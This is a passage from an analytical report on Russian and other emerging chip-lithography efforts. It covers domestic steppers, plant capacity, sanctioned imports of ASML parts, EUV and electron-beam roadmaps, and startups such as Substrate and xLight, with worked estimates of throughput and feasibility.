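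Sources disagree about the plant's full capacity. *В России запустят крупную фабрику мощностью 15 тыс. пластин в месяц* (Dexter, 2026) gives 15,000 wafers a month, while CNews cites a draft national project that gives 3,000. If a 130 nm chip has 30 printed layers and half are coarse enough for the Russian STP-350 stepper, the plant would need eight of these machines running continuously to process 15,000 wafers a month, or two to process 3,000. The STP-350, whose overlay accuracy is unpublished, would also have to align its layers with those printed by ASML machines.

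NM-Tech's finances make the lower number, or a later date, more likely. VEB.RF, the state development bank, opened a credit line of 116.4 billion roubles for the company in 2023. NM-Tech must repay it by the end of 2027, before the plant is due to reach full capacity.

Russia has enough demand for chips to support more domestic production. Konstantin Lapotko, a project manager at the firm SNDGLOBAL whom Dexter quotes, puts Russian demand for chips at 90 nm and coarser at about 30,000 wafers a month and says domestic plants process about 8,000. NM-Tech would close roughly two-thirds of that gap at its higher figure and one-seventh at its lower one. Finer chips have come from abroad. Taiwanese plants made the Russian-designed Baikal and Elbrus processors until TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, stopped shipments after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, according to The Insider, a Russian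 investigative outlet.

It is less clear whether Integral, the Belarusian state chipmaker, would use these machines. It is generally thought to work at about 350 nm and coarser. Avakov said in 2022 that neither country had a 300-millimetre plant, which implies that Integral's wafers are no larger than 200 millimetres. By these specifications it is the best match for the STP-350, and it is in the same city as Planar, but neither known order came from Integral.

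### Old ASML machines and their spare parts

ASML's PAS 5500 family dates from 1991. Tom's Hardware's *Russia bypasses sanctions and obtains spare parts* describes models ranging from a 365 nm machine with a resolution of 400 nm to a 193 nm scanner with a resolution of 90 nm. The best of them therefore already has the resolution that Russia hopes to reach with its third domestic machine.

The main evidence that Russian plants still run older ASML machines comes from the Dutch newspaper Trouw, which examined Russian customs records. Small Russian importers obtained parts for ASML machines at least 170 times between February 2022 and December 2023, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Firms Bought Dutch Microchip-Making Machine Parts via China* (2024). Most of the suppliers were Chinese, and the parts fit machines from the late 1990s and early 2000s. ASML said that it complied with sanctions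 and had not sold products to or dealt with Russian distributors in recent years. This is compatible with Trouw's findings because the parts have a large second-hand market, and ASML itself plans to support the PAS 5500 until 2035.

The customs records are good evidence that somebody in Russia is maintaining several of these machines, since a plant has little reason to keep buying parts for a machine it does not run. They are much weaker evidence of how many machines there are. The Curaçao Chronicle reports that the number of ASML machines in Russia is unclear, and it counts 170 parts where other outlets count 170 deliveries. *Evidence of rudimentary Russian chip manufacturing operations surfaces*, in the Dutch trade publication Bits&Chips, infers only that Russia has one or more active production lines and cautions that there is little direct evidence of chips being made for weapons.

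Whole machines may have arrived in the same way. The Ukrainian outlet Ekonomichna Pravda found that Russian plants use dozens of import companies to obtain Western electronics, including second-hand ASML equipment. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia is importing ASML equipment in parts to produce microchips* (2024) reports that this equipment enters the country in parts. If so, a lens or stage listed in a customs entry could be for a repair or for an additional machine, and a registry's staff could not tell which without seeing the machine it went into.

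Resale also makes the suppliers' records less useful. NM-Tech's plant contains used production equipment that its predecessor bought from AMD, an American chip designer that once ran its own plants. Dexter does not say whether this included lithography machines. If it did, ASML's original sales records would show AMD as the buyer, and an inspector would have to trace each serial number through every later sale.

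A Dutch criminal case provides the firmest evidence of a related trade in manufacturing knowledge. In July 2025 the Rotterdam district court sentenced a Russian engineer, who had worked for companies including ASML and the Dutch chipmaker NXP, to three years in prison. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-ASML Staffer Gets 3 Years in Jail for Stealing Trade Secrets* (2025) reports that the court found he had shared files on setting up chip production lines with a person in Russia. Before the trial, Cyprus Mail's *Ex-ASML employee faces IP theft and sanctions charges* (2024) reported that the charge sheet mentioned photolithography manuals. The court acquitted him of carrying similar files to Russia on USB sticks.

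The files were probably of limited use for building a lithography machine. Investigators found 105 ASML documents on the engineer's devices, but NRC reported that none was a blueprint for a machine, and specialists told the newspaper that the information was fairly generic. The judges, however, held that outdated information can still be of great value to a country with a much lower level of knowledge, according to the translation in Duane Morris' *Netherlands* (2025). Both assessments can be right, since generic instructions for running a process would help a plant that already owns old machines. The engineer's former wife also told investigators that he had been in contact with Russian scientists about a new plant for 28 nm chips. She was describing intentions in late 2023, and there is no sign that anyone built the plant.

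### The 65 nm and 28 nm plans

Russia's official targets for finer chips have slipped by years.

| Node | Earlier target | Latest public position |
|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | end of 2025 | NM-Tech still developing its process (August 2026) |
| 65 nm | 2026 | no clear date; the June 2026 plan starts at 55–40 nm |
| 28 nm | 2027 | five years after 55–40 nm production (June 2026) |
| 14 nm | 2030 | new plant complete by 2036 (October 2026) |

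Dexter (2026) reports in *В России планируют производство 28-нанометровых чипов* that the June plan is for a plant that would begin with 55 to 40 nm chips and move to 28 nm five years later. Even if the plant started production in 2028, which seems very early, its 28 nm chips would arrive in 2033, six years after the earlier target.

The October plan is part of the strategy for a proposed merged company, the United Microelectronics Company. CNews obtained the document, which schedules preparatory work on a 300-millimetre plant, including a basic 14 nm process, from 2027 to 2029, and completion of the building by 2036. NM-Tech is building another 300-millimetre line on its own timetable. It is unclear whether either is the plant in the June plan. In the strategy's most optimistic scenario, the merged group would have revenue of 2.56 trillion roubles, or about $32 billion at 80 roubles to the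 dollar, according to CNews' *Россия заработает 2,56 триллиона на своих чипах* (2026).

Neither of ZNTC's steppers could serve these plants, because both take wafers no larger than 200 millimetres. Unless Russia develops 300-millimetre machines in time, it will have to import them, most likely second-hand or from China. This would help a registry slightly, because a new 300-millimetre plant in Russia would probably contain machines that a foreign supplier had recorded.

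### What a plant needs besides lithography

ASML says its machines cannot produce chips alone. In correspondence that the Dutch news programme Nieuwsuur (2025) published, the company wrote that a chipmaker needs machines from several suppliers, for example in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands.

Making a single layer takes several machines besides the lithography machine. A deposition tool first lays a thin film on the wafer, often by letting gases react at the surface. Another tool spreads the light-sensitive coating, called resist. After exposure and development, an etching tool uses reactive gas, usually as a plasma, to remove the film wherever the resist is gone. For some layers the plant instead uses an ion implanter, which fires atoms such as boron or phosphorus into the uncovered silicon to change how it conducts. Inspection tools measure the width and position of the lines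 and check for defects.

Any of these tools can limit the node a plant reaches. If the etcher leaves sloping walls, a sharp 130 nm line in the resist becomes a ragged one in the silicon. The resist must also suit the wavelength. Resists made for 365 nm light absorb 193 nm light so strongly that it barely gets below their surface. A plant that buys ZNTC's second machine will therefore also need a different supply of chemicals.

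Mapper's plant, for example, has more than 30 pieces of equipment, and only one is the ASML stepper. Shamiryan's list also includes deposition and deep-etching systems from SPTS, a British maker, and an alignment tool from EVG of Austria. Nanoindustry's *started production of elements for lithography equipment* (2014) adds etching equipment from Lam Research, an American company. If a Russian machine replaced the stepper, the plant would still depend almost as much on foreign equipment.

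The government has begun to address one gap, inspection equipment. On 6 July 2026 the industry ministry gave ZNTC a 2.37 billion rouble contract to develop a scanning electron microscope for checking chips. It is meant to replace Japanese instruments that sanctions have cut off, according to CNews' *Разработчик российского литографа создаст суверенный электронный микроскоп на замену Hitachi* (2026). The contract is worth 43% as much as the one for the entire 130 nm stepper, which gives some idea of what supporting equipment costs. ZNTC is also developing a system to find defects as small as 45 nm on wafer surfaces, www1.ru reports.

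### Masks and the electron-beam machine

Any defect on a mask can appear in every field the machine prints. A lens with four-to-one reduction shrinks errors along with the pattern, so a line 40 nm out of place on the mask lands 10 nm out of place on the wafer, which is still a serious error for a 65 nm chip.

Planar is developing a set of seven machines in this area, which Dexter (2026), in *Чипы без ASML*, lists:

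- a pattern generator that writes masks for 90 to 65 nm chips
- a system for checking the pattern on a finished mask
- a system for measuring the coordinates of its features
- a laser tool for repairing defects
- a system for inspecting half-tone coatings
- a system for detecting defects that handling or processing has introduced
- a tool that transfers alignment marks to the back of a wafer

The half-tone coatings are the most informative item. A half-tone mask lets a little light through its dark areas, shifted in phase so that it partly cancels the light at the edges of each feature. This sharpens the image and lets a plant work at a lower k1. Equipment for inspecting such masks suggests the developers expect to need these techniques at 90 nm and below.

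Most of the seven are due in 2026 and the last in 2027, well before Russia could have its own 90 nm scanner. Until then, masks made with them could be used in the ASML machines that Russian plants already run. The Zelenograd mask centre, which is close to both Mikron and NM-Tech, would be the obvious first user, although Dexter's list does not name one.

Roman Tinyaev, a partner at the consultancy Strategy Partners, told CNews that Planar has the main expertise for this equipment, while Russia orders, integrates and pays for it. He was speaking of the mask project, but the work on the steppers is probably divided the same way.

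ZNTC also has an electron-beam system, which needs no mask. It steers a fine beam across the resist to draw the pattern directly on a mask or a wafer. In July 2026 CNews reported that prototypes existed and were being tested, citing a tender to transport them. The stated figure of 150 nm is ambiguous. If it is the smallest line the beam can draw, the machine could in principle write mask features that print at about 38 nm after a four-to-one reduction, provided it also places them accurately enough. If it refers to the chips made with the masks, the machine is far less capable.

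Electron-beam writing is too slow for producing chips in volume. The minimum writing time is:

T = D × A / I

D is the electric charge the resist needs per unit area, A is the area to be exposed and I is the beam current. ZNTC has not published the current, so this example uses plausible values for a single-beam machine. Exposing half of a 200-millimetre wafer (157 square centimetres) at 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre with a current of 100 nanoamperes takes 157,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, for one layer. The STP-350 exposes 43 such wafers an hour. An electron-beam machine is therefore suited to making masks, each of which is exposed once and then used for thousands of wafers, and to prototypes or very small batches.

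Mapper Lithography tried to overcome this limit with 65,000 parallel beams. The Moscow plant made the electron lenses for them, which were among the machine's most difficult components. In the Nanoindustry interview, Shamiryan said that engineers were testing the machine in Grenoble and that its resolution was about 40 nm. Mapper went bankrupt before the design became a commercial success, and ASML bought its patents. The Russian state now controls the Moscow plant, but there is no public evidence that it still makes the lenses or that ZNTC uses them.

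### The 2030 replacement programme

The mask project is part of a state programme for chipmaking equipment that plans to spend more than 240 billion roubles. The programme aims to replace about 70% of imported equipment and materials by 2030. At 80 roubles to the dollar, its budget is about $3 billion, roughly a third of what ASML earned in 2025 from maintaining and upgrading machines it had already sold. The budget is also only about twice NM-Tech's credit line for a single plant.

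The 70% target is unclear because it could refer to types of equipment, numbers of machines or the value of purchases. Under any of these definitions, a plant could meet it and still depend on imports, since a wafer has to pass through every step. If the missing 30% included ion implanters, for instance, a plant with domestic steppers and etchers would still need foreign implanters to make a working chip. Plants that already own foreign tools would not stop at once, but they would still need parts for them.

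The timetable looks optimistic too. The government signed the contract for the electron microscope only in July 2026. If that project takes five years, as the 130 nm stepper contract allowed, development will end in mid-2031. Plants will have to wait longer for the first production models.

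## Are Russia's plans for extreme-ultraviolet and other advanced machines credible?

Russia's plan for an extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machine is based on sound physics and has an experienced laboratory behind it, but its timetable is not credible. The Institute for Physics of Microstructures, a state laboratory in Nizhny Novgorod, plans a small first machine by 2028 and one for nodes below 10 nm by 2036. In 2022 the same researchers expected to finish a 7 nm machine by 2028. Other Russian groups are working on maskless machines that write with many electron beams or X-rays. There appears to be no public report of a complete machine from any of these projects.

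### The 11.2 nm roadmap

The roadmap became public in September 2025, when data scientist Dmitrii Kuznetsov posted it on X after a Russian microelectronics conference. Tom's Hardware's *Russia outlines EUV litho chipmaking tool roadmap through 2037* lists three stages.

| | 2026–2028 | 2029–2032 | 2033–2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node | 40 nm | 28 nm, possibly 14 nm | below 10 nm |
| Mirrors in the projection optics | 2 | 4 | 6 |
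| Field | up to 3 × 3 mm | 26 × 0.5 mm | up to 26 × 2 mm |
| Overlay | 10 nm | 5 nm | 2 nm |
| Wafers per hour | more than 5 | more than 50 | more than 100 |

The long, narrow fields of the later machines are presumably scanner slits, so each printed area would be much larger.

The fullest account of the physics is *New concept for the development of high-performance X-ray lithography* (2024) by Nikolai Chkhalo, a deputy director of the institute. Russian researchers often call EUV light X-rays. Chkhalo thinks copying ASML would fail technically and commercially, because Russia's chip market is too small to pay for machines that cost more than €300 million each. He proposes a cheaper, slower machine that would print equally fine features.

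The institute would use 11.2 nm light from laser-heated xenon gas, whereas ASML uses 13.5 nm light from molten tin. By the resolution formula, the shorter wavelength could produce the same 13 nm features with a numerical aperture of 0.27 instead of 0.33. Chkhalo calculates that the smaller aperture would greatly simplify the shape of the mirrors.

The mirrors would also reflect more light. An EUV mirror is a stack of very thin alternating layers, and each boundary reflects a little of the light. The institute's best ruthenium–beryllium mirrors reflect 72.2%, though at 11.4 nm, compared with a record of 70.15% for the molybdenum–silicon type that ASML uses. Because the light bounces off 12 surfaces on its way, about 41% more light would reach the wafer: (72.2 / 70.15)¹² = 1.41.

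The strongest practical argument for xenon is that it is an inert gas and does not coat the optics. ASML's machines use tin, a few nanometres of which can ruin a mirror, so they need hydrogen to carry it away. The hydrogen restricts the choice of materials and shortens the life of the thin film that protects the mask. Xenon also flows from a simple nozzle, so the machine would not need to time its laser to hit tiny droplets. Chkhalo expects the whole machine to draw about 100 kilowatts, compared with about a megawatt for ASML's.

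Some of his comparisons probably overstate the Russian design's advantages. He writes that users of ASML's machines must change the collector, the mirror that gathers light from the plasma, about every two weeks. His source is a 2014 conference paper, published about four years before chipmakers began volume production with EUV. Xenon plasma also emits fast ions that wear away the mirrors and the nozzle, and the institute has not yet solved that problem.

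### Is there enough light?

Xenon converts less of the laser's energy into usable light than tin does (2–4% in experiments, against 6%), partly because xenon gas absorbs some of the light it emits. Chkhalo expects to recover much of the difference through a better collector and fewer protective measures. He estimates that a machine with a 3.6-kilowatt laser could process sixty 300 mm wafers an hour, compared with 160 an hour for an ASML machine with a 21.5-kilowatt laser.

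Multiplying the efficiencies he lists gives 58 wafers an hour, so the estimate follows from its inputs. But some of those inputs are hoped-for values. The laser had reached only about 1 kilowatt in 2024, though its developers were confident of reaching 2.4 to 3.6 kilowatts, and the 20% gain from better resist was a calculation. With a 1-kilowatt laser and no gain from the resist, the same method gives about 13 wafers an hour.

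The 2025 roadmap raises the final target to more than 100 wafers. Two of Chkhalo's more optimistic options would together just reach it. Conversion of 4% instead of 3% would raise output from 60 wafers to 80, and removing one of the mirrors that light the mask would add about 30%, bringing the total to 104.

### Testing the first stage

A 200 mm wafer has an area of about 31,400 mm², so covering it with 3 × 3 mm fields takes about 3,500 exposures. At five wafers an hour, the machine has 720 seconds per wafer, or about 0.2 seconds to expose each field and move to the next, even if loading and alignment take no time. Russia's 350 nm stepper, the STP-350, has about 1.7 seconds per field.

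Chkhalo gives 30 millijoules per square centimetre as a typical dose for ASML's machines. At that dose, each field needs 2.7 millijoules, which is 27 milliwatts at the wafer if the exposure takes half of the 0.2 seconds. With his reflectivities, and assuming four mirrors to light the mask, about 5% of the collected light would reach the wafer. The plasma would therefore have to supply about half a watt of usable light, which would take a laser of about 18 watts at 3% conversion.

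This is optimistic because it assumes that the collector catches all the light. In *Extreme ultraviolet radiation source based on xenon plasma*, Abramov, Golubev and colleagues found that the glowing region is much larger than the laser's focal spot, which makes its light harder to focus. But even if the losses were ten times greater, the existing 1-kilowatt laser would be powerful enough. The laser would also have to fire often, because at ten pulses a second each field would receive only one pulse, and any variation between pulses would change the width of the printed lines.

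The stage that carries the wafer looks like a bigger problem. It must move three millimetres and come to rest in the other 0.1 seconds. If half of that time goes on letting vibrations die away, the stage must accelerate at about 4.8 metres per second squared, half the acceleration of gravity. That is not extreme for a precision machine, but to achieve 10 nm overlay the stage must then hold its position to within a few nanometres, in a vacuum, 3,500 times per wafer.

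The weakest part of Chkhalo's case concerns stages, for which he offers less evidence than for mirrors or lasers. He writes that the institute has some experience with scanning systems, and that Russia has experts in electric drives and in measuring position with light. He concludes from this that the problem can be solved, and he may be right.

The first machine would still be useful if it missed the target. At half a second per field it would expose two wafers an hour, which is plenty for Chkhalo's main purpose of testing components and developing resists and processes. It would be a poor production machine even if it met the target, because each field has room for a chip of at most nine square millimetres, and a plant could make a larger one only by joining neighbouring fields precisely.

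The optics for this stage are fairly undemanding, because printing 40 nm features with 11.2 nm light at a k1 of 0.43 requires a numerical aperture of only 0.12. A first prototype therefore seems possible by about 2030 if the money is available, but it would be a research instrument.

### The missing parts

Mirror accuracy may be the largest gap between the first stage and the last. Chkhalo reports mirrors whose shape is accurate to 0.6–0.8 nm and says this satisfies the Maréchal criterion, a standard test for near-perfect optics. The criterion allows an error of about a fourteenth of the wavelength, or 0.8 nm here, but it applies to the light leaving the whole system. A bump on a mirror shifts the reflected light by twice the bump's height, and the errors of several mirrors accumulate.

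If the errors are independent, each mirror must be accurate to about 0.28 nm in a two-mirror system and about 0.16 nm in a six-mirror system. The institute would have to improve on its 2024 figures by a factor of two to three for the first machine and roughly four to five for the last. The first gap is less worrying than the second because careful alignment can cancel some errors and a blurrier image could be acceptable in a prototype.

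Chkhalo hopes to use silicon-based resists, because silicon absorbs light strongly at wavelengths below 12.4 nm. A 50 nm layer of PMMA, a common resist material, absorbs only 23% of 13.5 nm light. A silicon-based resist should absorb more at 11.2 nm, but the evidence is a calculation for HSQ, a resist used in electron-beam work. Stronger absorption may not reduce the dose needed, because the dose also depends on the resist's chemistry. The institute and a local university have developed sensitive PMMA resists for 13.5 nm, which might serve as a fallback.

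Masks are difficult because the light reflects from the whole stack of layers. A flaw buried in one layer can spoil the reflection without showing on the surface, so inspectors must check the mask with light close to the working wavelength. The institute has a prototype microscope for this, but it works at 13.8 nm and its camera limits its resolution to 140 nm. Chkhalo says the optics themselves could resolve about 30 nm.

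A cheaper lithography machine would not make the masks cheaper. Chkhalo writes that a set of masks can cost $10 million or more. At $10 million, a small Russian plant making 1,000 wafers of one design would spend $10,000 per wafer on masks. He cites the small Russian market as a reason not to copy ASML, but it also counts to some extent against his own machine.

Industry sceptics focus on the unusual wavelength, 11.2 nm. In *Russia unveils 10-year roadmap for EUV lithography development*, Lee and Kuo report doubts about the optics, lasers, polishing equipment and resists, all of which would need redesigning. They add that there is no evidence Russia can mass-produce the mirrors or a high-power light source. *Russia plans EUV chipmaking tools that it says will be cheaper*, from Tom's Hardware, estimates that building a separate supply base for this wavelength would take years, perhaps more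 than a decade.

Chkhalo supports the sceptics when he attributes ASML's success to an unusually open project that combined the best components from around the world, and doubts that a single country could repeat it. A simpler design leaves fewer hard problems, but at a wavelength of 11.2 nm Russia could not use mirrors or masks made for 13.5 nm, even if somebody would sell them.

### The case in its favour

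The institute has already done some of this work for ASML. Chkhalo says it collaborated with ASML and the optics maker Zeiss from the mid-1990s until 2014, and that the work led to about 20 joint patents. The institute made thin protective films for ASML's experimental machines, and ASML used one of the institute's instruments to compare light sources from different developers. By 2011 the institute had built a test stand for 13.5 nm lithography, designed to print 30 nm features. Probably few other laboratories without a commercial lithography programme have comparable experience.

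There could also be a market for the machine. EUV can print some fine layers in one exposure instead of several, and Chkhalo argues that 60 wafers an hour is enough for plants outside the world's five largest chipmakers. If the machine worked and was much cheaper than ASML's, it might attract buyers abroad, including in countries that cannot buy from ASML. In this best case, Russia would have a usable 28 nm scanner in the early 2030s and could start exporting later in the decade. That would require every difficult component to arrive roughly on schedule, which has not happened so far.

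### The earlier promise of a 7 nm machine

The roadmap is largely a later version of a plan from the Institute of Applied Physics, the parent body of Chkhalo's institute. Tom's Hardware reported on that plan, which was for a machine using 11.3 nm light, and included Chkhalo's explanation of it. The plan called for a fully working "alpha" machine by 2024, a version by 2026 that was ready for mass production but not yet at full speed, and the final 7 nm machine in 2028.

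There is no public sign of the alpha machine, and the later roadmap schedules the first machine for 2026 to 2028, which implies that nobody finished the alpha. The final product was originally due in 2028, but within about three years its planned date slipped to 2036.

In 2024 Chkhalo planned six mirrors for the second-stage machine, but the 2025 roadmap has four. Neither report on the roadmap mentions a budget, and Chkhalo's paper acknowledges funding only from a state research assignment. The roadmap also has Russia completing a 40 nm EUV machine before it is likely to finish its conventional 90 nm scanner.

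### How long ASML's route took

Research on EUV lithography began in the 1980s, and chipmakers first used it in production around the end of 2018. The papers Chkhalo cites help to date the steps in between. American researchers described an integrated test stand in 2001, and ASML's engineers reported on machines with a full-sized field in 2008. By 2012, pilot machines were good enough for users to compare their costs with those of older methods.

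Production came about 17 years after the test stand, 10 years after the first full-field results and 6 years after the pilot machines. If Russia took as long, counting from the small machine due in 2028 as its test stand, production would start in 2045. Counting from the scanner due in 2032, it would start in 2042 if that scanner matches the first full-field stage, or in 2038 if it matches the pilot machines. All three dates are later than the roadmap's 2036, and they assume that the 2028 and 2032 machines arrive on time.

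Russia could be faster than ASML was because it knows that EUV works and has set itself an easier throughput target. Chkhalo blames many of ASML's worst technical problems on its insistence on high throughput, which seems fair. However, ASML had the world's best suppliers and large customers waiting for the product. Russia looks unlikely to have an EUV machine in production use before 2040.

### Many electron beams

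In August 2026 Russian developers announced a multi-beam electron-beam machine that would need neither masks nor EUV mirrors. Dexter (2026), in *В России разработали многолучевой литограф, который в 3000 раз быстрее обычного*, reports a claim that it would expose a wafer in five to seven minutes. The title's figure of 3,000 comes from the developers' comparison with a single-beam machine, which they say needs one and a half to two weeks.

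The title overstates progress by saying that Russia has "developed" the machine. TechRadar's *Russia's new lithograph could arrive already behind the rest of the world* reports that only the multicathode, the component that emits the electrons, exists and has passed tests. It is an array of sharp tips, each with a radius of 1.5 to 2 nm, on a single base. Foreign designs usually split one beam into many, so separate emitters could make the machine simpler and cheaper. The National Technology Initiative, a state programme, supported the research, according to CNews. The developers expect a prototype in about three years.

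By the writing-time formula for electron beams, they still have to achieve a total current of about 44 microamperes to expose half the area of a 200-millimetre wafer in six minutes at 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre. This is about 440 times the current in the earlier single-beam example, and the tips must share it evenly or some lines will be wider than others.

The machine must also switch the beams on and off. If it draws the pattern in 10 nm squares, a wafer has about 310 trillion of them, so the electronics would have to send nearly 900 billion on-or-off instructions a second. Sergey Sazonov, a microelectronics expert at the National Technology Initiative, called the idea promising but said much work remained. Mapper Lithography's failure with its own multi-beam machine is another reason for caution. Russia could conceivably build a prototype by 2029, but not a production machine.

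### X-rays without a mask

The state has also paid for a machine that uses 13.5 nm light without a fixed mask. Tom's Hardware's *Russia Invests in Home Grown X-Ray Lithography Tech* reports a contract of 670 million roubles ($8.5 million) from the industry ministry to MIET, a technical university in Zelenograd. ZNTC had put in more than 300 million roubles by April 2022, according to ICT.Moscow's *Microchip Production Device to Be Created in Moscow* (2022).

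The design replaces the mask with an array of tiny shutters that open and close to form the pattern. The light would come from a plasma or from a synchrotron, a ring-shaped accelerator in which circulating electrons give off intense X-rays. MIET's *University scientists develop a domestic maskless lithograph* states a goal of making chips at 28 nm or finer, but the first stage is limited to making and testing models of the shutter array.

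A related design shows how slow this approach could be. *Project of X-ray optical scheme of a lithograph* (Malyshev, Chkhalo and Yakunin, 2023) proposed optics that shrink 200 nm holes to spots of 10 to 20 nm. Using an existing Moscow synchrotron, the team expected to expose at most one-fourteenth of a 100-millimetre wafer per hour. A 200-millimetre wafer has four times the area, so each layer would take at least 56 hours, compared with the 44 hours estimated for a single electron beam. A brighter source would help, but the published design suits research samples.

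The most ambitious idea is "Orel-7", an experimental machine that would use X-rays with a wavelength of about 0.7 nm from SKIF, a new synchrotron near Novosibirsk. The programme of a February 2026 seminar calls it a "project vision". The organisers wanted participants to decide whether a lithography station was worth building and, if so, what it might cost and who might pay. If one is built, anyone compiling a registry will have to decide whether an experimental station on a shared accelerator counts as a lithography machine.

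## Which other states and new firms are building lithography machines?

Outside Russia, Belarus and China, no new maker appears to have a lithography machine that prints wafers in volume. Much of the attention has gone to three young firms, Substrate and xLight in the United States and Lace Lithography in Norway. Lace has printed simple patterns with helium atoms, Substrate has released images that outsiders have not verified, and xLight is building a light source to attach to ASML's machines. All three aim at the most advanced chips, while Russia is still working towards nodes that leading chipmakers reached more than two decades ago.

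### Which equipment counts?

This section covers whether anyone other than ASML, Nikon or Canon has built a machine that prints circuit patterns on wafers. A lot of equipment sold as lithography equipment does an easier job, and a country could make all of it and still be far from building a stepper. Packaging machines print the wiring that joins finished chips together, usually with lines a micrometre wide or more. Display machines print on large glass panels. Many laboratories use mask aligners, which hold a full-size mask against the wafer or just above it and so need no lens to shrink the pattern.

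Electron-beam machines pass the test because the beam can write a circuit directly on a wafer. Vistec Electron Beam, a German firm, makes them for photonics (chips that handle light) and advanced semiconductors, according to AZoNano's *Vistec Showcases Momentum in E-Beam Lithography for Photonics and Advanced Semiconductor Applications* (2026). Commercial machines that expose small shapes instead of points take less than the 44 hours per layer estimated for a single fine beam, but they are still much too slow for volume production. A registry could cover Vistec with little difficulty by asking it for sales and service records, as it would ask ASML.

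Some new techniques make finer patterns without a new lithography machine. AlixLabs, a firm in Lund, Sweden, uses etching to double the density of a printed pattern. Evertiq's *AlixLabs ska testa atomlageretsning för fördubblad mönstertäthet* (2026) reports that AlixLabs has begun a six-month project on a pilot line at Imec, a Belgian chip research centre. If the technique works, it would turn lines that repeat every 76 nm, about the limit for a 193 nm immersion machine, into lines that repeat every 38 nm.

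### South Korea, Taiwan, India, Iran and North Korea

It is not known whether any of these five states has its own programme. Finding out would require searching tenders, patents and trade press in each country's languages. Until someone does this, a registry's staff should treat the status of all five as unknown.

Even after a careful search, finding no reports of a machine would be stronger evidence that none exists in some of these countries than in others. Tom's Hardware's *ASML CEO confirms direct talks with Elon Musk about TeraFab* notes that South Korea's and Taiwan's large chipmakers already order from ASML. They therefore have little need for a domestic machine, but a local firm that built one would want them as customers and would probably advertise it. An Indian programme would probably be visible too, at least if it were publicly funded. Iran and North Korea have more reason to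 hide a machine, and either could use one in a small plant without seeking an outside buyer. Even Russia, which tends to publicise its machines, announced its 350 nm stepper only after assembling it.

### The three best-known new firms

| | Substrate | xLight | Lace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | United States | United States | Norway |
| Method | X-rays from a particle accelerator | free-electron laser feeding ASML scanners | beam of helium atoms |
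| Smallest feature shown | comparable to ASML's finest, by its own account | none yet | 50 nm |
| Funding | $100 million | $150 million federal award; in talks for $350 million more | about $40 million, plus EU grants |
| Stage | demonstrations, no product on sale in late 2025 | prototype due in 2028 | prototypes; test tool due around 2029 |

There appear to be no public throughput figures for any of them.

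### Substrate's X-ray machine

Substrate, a San Francisco firm, emerged from secrecy in October 2025 with a machine that uses a particle accelerator as its light source. Such sources generally make X-rays from fast electrons, as synchrotrons do. Tom's Hardware's *American startup Substrate promises 2nm-class chipmaking with particle accelerators* reports that the firm promises results equivalent to the 2 nm node at a tenth of the cost of EUV. The features would be several times larger than 2 nm.

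Bits&Chips' *US startup Substrate raises $100M to take on ASML and TSMC* places the dimensions Substrate claims "in high-NA EUV territory". High-NA machines are ASML's newest and have a numerical aperture of 0.55, compared with 0.33 for its standard EUV machines. At the same k1, the larger aperture reduces the smallest printable feature from 13 nm to about 8 nm. If Substrate can print comparable patterns reliably, it has matched the resolution of ASML's high-NA machines.

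The evidence for that is thin. Substrate says it has run demonstrations at US national laboratories and in San Francisco, and it has released high-resolution images. Reuters could not independently verify them, according to Particle.news' *Substrate Touts X-Ray Lithography Breakthrough After $100 Million Raise*. Even if genuine, the images would not establish the machine's overlay accuracy or throughput. Little seems to have appeared about the firm's progress since then.

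Hutcheson (2025), in *Substrate X-Ray Lithography*, a note for the analysis firm TechInsights, was sceptical of Substrate. He noted that a little-known company with nothing to sell had received "jaw-dropping coverage" in major newspapers, and that the key fact behind the stories was its $100 million of funding at a $1 billion valuation. Bloomberg Government's *Thiel-Backed Chip Startup Is Seeking to Crack ASML Dominance* (2025) also considered the firm unlikely to succeed, since ASML's technology took decades to develop.

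SemiAnalysis' *How to Kill 2 Monopolies with 1 Tool* puts the price of one EUV machine, the equipment Substrate wants to replace, at $225 million, more than twice what Substrate had raised. It estimates that one machine can produce more than $650 million worth of finished wafers a year. Spread over five years, the machine costs $45 million a year, or about 7% of that value. A much cheaper machine would therefore not by itself deliver the dramatically cheaper wafers Substrate promises. Most of the saving would have to come from elsewhere, such as printing in one exposure what other plants print in several.

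heise online's *Chip lithography with X-rays aims to challenge ASML and TSMC* reports that Substrate plans to build complete chip plants around the machine rather than sell it. This makes the task much harder, because the firm must also master all the other steps of chipmaking.

At least one other firm, Inversion Semiconductor, is trying something similar, as Li reported in August 2026 in *Inversion Semiconductor targets ASML with particle-accelerator X-ray lithography*.

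### xLight's free-electron laser

xLight fails the test for a complete machine, because it is building only the light source. Its first prototype is meant to feed existing EUV scanners, which ASML makes, at a research complex in Albany, New York, from 2028. The US government signed a preliminary letter of intent in December 2025. According to NIST, the federal standards agency that runs the programme, the Commerce Department would receive $150 million of equity in return for up to $150 million in incentives. xLight (2026) announced the final award on 2 June 2026. Later that month Dina (2026), in *xLight EUV bet*, reported that the firm was in talks to raise another $350 million.

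A free-electron laser sends fast electrons through a long row of magnets with alternating poles, called an undulator. The electrons weave from side to side and give off light, which gathers them into thin bunches. The bunches then emit in step, so the light becomes far more intense. The wavelength is:

λ = (λu / 2γ²) × (1 + K²/2)

λu is the distance over which the magnets repeat, γ (gamma) is the electrons' total energy divided by their energy at rest, and K measures how strongly the magnets bend their path. As an illustration, take magnets that repeat every 3 centimetres and a K of 1. Electrons then need an energy of about 660 million electronvolts to produce 13.5 nm light, and about 1.7 billion to produce the 2 nm light that xLight hopes to reach eventually. If the accelerator adds 20 million electronvolts per metre, a plausible rate, its accelerating sections alone would be 33 metres long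 in the first case and 86 metres in the second.

This is why xLight wants to put the laser outside the plant and share it among up to 16 scanners. Nguyen (2026), who works at xLight, describes an accelerator that recovers much of the electrons' remaining energy by passing them through it again after they have given off their light.

Free-electron lasers could produce EUV light with much less electricity than ASML's tin-plasma method. TrendForce's *Musk Signals Interest in FEL-EUV for Terafab* (2026) reports an estimate that a kilowatt of EUV light takes 4.4 megawatts of input power with tin plasma and, in theory, about 0.7 megawatts with a free-electron laser. For 16 scanners using a kilowatt each, the difference is about 59 megawatts, which would cost $52 million a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

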